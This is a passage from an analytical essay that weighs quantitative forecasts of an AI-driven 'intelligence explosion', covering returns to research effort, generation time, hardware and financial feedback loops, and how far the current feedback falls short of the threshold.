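| Room for improvement, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 |

They spread the probability evenly across the last range and evenly on a logarithmic scale across the others. As software approaches its limit, r falls steadily to zero.

They arrive at that limit by comparing AI with people. They suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes $10^{28}$ operations, while a person's learning by age 30 takes the equivalent of perhaps $10^{24}$. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore be a gain of about four factors of ten, with a range of two to six. They add another four to ten because better data, freedom from the brain's physical constraints and direct communication between copies could improve on human learning. Their guesses for these further gains added up to as many as 14, but they cut that to 10 to avoid counting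 some gains twice. For comparison, the largest documented gain in training efficiency that they found is two factors of ten in three years.

| AI progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

A year of progress in these figures means a year of combined software and compute progress at recent rates, although only software improves in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and compute each supplied half of recent progress, so three years of combined progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

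Most of the speed-up comes from the initial jump. If we run their formulas with every input at its median, software progress begins at eight times the recent pace and speeds up by only another 17 per cent. It peaks after about three months, and by the end of the year it is below three times the recent pace. Software doubles 26 times in that year, compared with 32 times if the pace had stayed at eight times. Those 26 doublings correspond to just over three years of AI progress.

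The typical "explosion" in this forecast is a large one-time gain from automation that later fades. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could still accept most of it. But the simulations with ten years of progress require both a high r and a distant limit.

The initial jump may also be too large, since weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden also simulate a gradual build-up over five years. That simulation gives a 32 per cent chance of ten years' progress in one year, up from 18 per cent, but it also starts with a higher r and more room for improvement.

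Surveys suggest that a similar outcome is less likely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert polled in August 2025 gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 per cent.

### The time between rounds

Automated researchers cannot use a better model until someone has built it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to complete this feedback loop once the *generation time*. If generation time stays above some minimum, only a finite number of generations fit into any finite period. Each generation can improve A only by a finite factor, so A cannot become infinite in that period, however large the factors grow. Models in which A becomes infinite assume that generation time shrinks towards zero.

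Progress can still be faster than exponential while remaining finite at every date. For example, if A starts at 10 and grows at a rate of A ln A per year, it reaches about 520 after one year, 25 million after two and $10^{20}$ after three. The usual models cannot produce this kind of growth because they make the growth rate a fixed power of A. Ord calls that power r. In the notation of the Jones equation, it equals 1 + λ − β, not λ/β. With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, λ/β is 1.2 and Ord's r is 1.05. The threshold is 1 for both quantities.

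Generation time can matter long before calculated progress reaches infinity. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more, yet in their calculation each doubling from the third onwards takes less than three months. If a company can update its AI researchers only once every three months, then with the same λ and β, progress becomes ten times as fast after a little over three years instead of 17 months.

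Companies could shorten the wait for better models by improving an existing model through post-training, or by using efficiency gains to make training runs shorter. Davidson and Houlden tested the second option by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. This changed the estimated chance of making three years' progress in one year by only about one percentage point. That result is reassuring only if training runs can keep getting shorter without producing worse models.

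### Feedback through hardware and the economy

The forecasts so far hold chips fixed, but better AI could help design chips, and its revenue could pay for more of them. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) provides a general theory of such connected feedback loops, which Cunningham and colleagues build on.

Feedback loops that are each too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose that one per cent better software raises the yearly gain in software by 0.6 per cent and in hardware by 0.5 per cent, and that one per cent better hardware raises the yearly gain in hardware by 0.6 per cent and in software by 0.5 per cent. Neither field can accelerate alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both improve by one per cent, the yearly gain in each rises by 1.1 per cent, so both accelerate. According to Chan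 and colleagues' summary, the 2026 paper finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

Financial loops work the same way. More capable AI systems bring in money, which buys chips for training, experiments and running AI researchers. In Cunningham and colleagues' condition, these contributions add to the strength of the core software loop. If that loop had a strength of 0.56, as in the calibration with a fourfold gain, the financial loops would have to supply another 0.44 to bring the total to 1.

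This is already happening at individual companies, since revenue at the leading developers has grown about threefold a year, but it is hard to detect across the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. These loops are much slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take years to build. They make an acceleration over a decade more likely, but they lend little support to forecasts of one within months.

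### How large the shortfall is

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, argues that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, it would have to be only 1.8 times stronger, but their own figures can easily yield a factor in Naam's range.

The 9 per cent figure is calculated as if the staff's estimate of a fourfold gain were accurate and applied to total research effort. But experiment compute does not increase when staff work faster. If labour has a weight of one third, making it four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold.

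| Gain since February 2025 | Average gain in effort per ECI point | How much stronger the loop must be | Time until the threshold if the gain per point keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, total effort | 8.7% | 1.8 times | already passed |
| Twofold, total effort | 4.3% | 3.6 times | 11 months |
| Fourfold, labour only | 2.9% | 5.3 times | 2 years |
| Twofold, labour only | 1.4% | 11 times | 5 years |

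The last two rows seem more realistic because staff were describing their own work. On this evidence, the sceptics are right that the loop was far too weak in mid-2026.

They have weaker evidence for concluding that the loop will stay too weak. The percentages are averages over 16 ECI points, and AI contributed almost nothing to research at the start of that period. If the gain per point has risen in a straight line from zero, the latest point was worth twice the average. The last column extends that line from Claude Opus 4.8, assuming the ECI rises by 14 points a year. A loop that is too weak by a factor of five at the average gain would then reach the threshold in about two years, and one too weak by a factor of 11 would reach it in about five.

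The straight line is only an illustration, but evidence suggests that the gains are rising. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent five months later. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep increasing. It could level off if agents exhaust the improvements within their reach, as in the apple-picking model, or if experiments become the main constraint.

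An explosion could follow soon only if the sceptics are wrong about $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ and each new model adds much more to total research effort than models have added on average so far, which is hard if labour's weight stays near a third. If AI systems could do all the research and an explosion still never came, those who expect one would have to be wrong about r. With compute fixed, r would have to be below 1, as it is in Ho and Whitfill's correction. Even then, automation could bring a large one-time speed-up like the one in Davidson and Houlden's median case.
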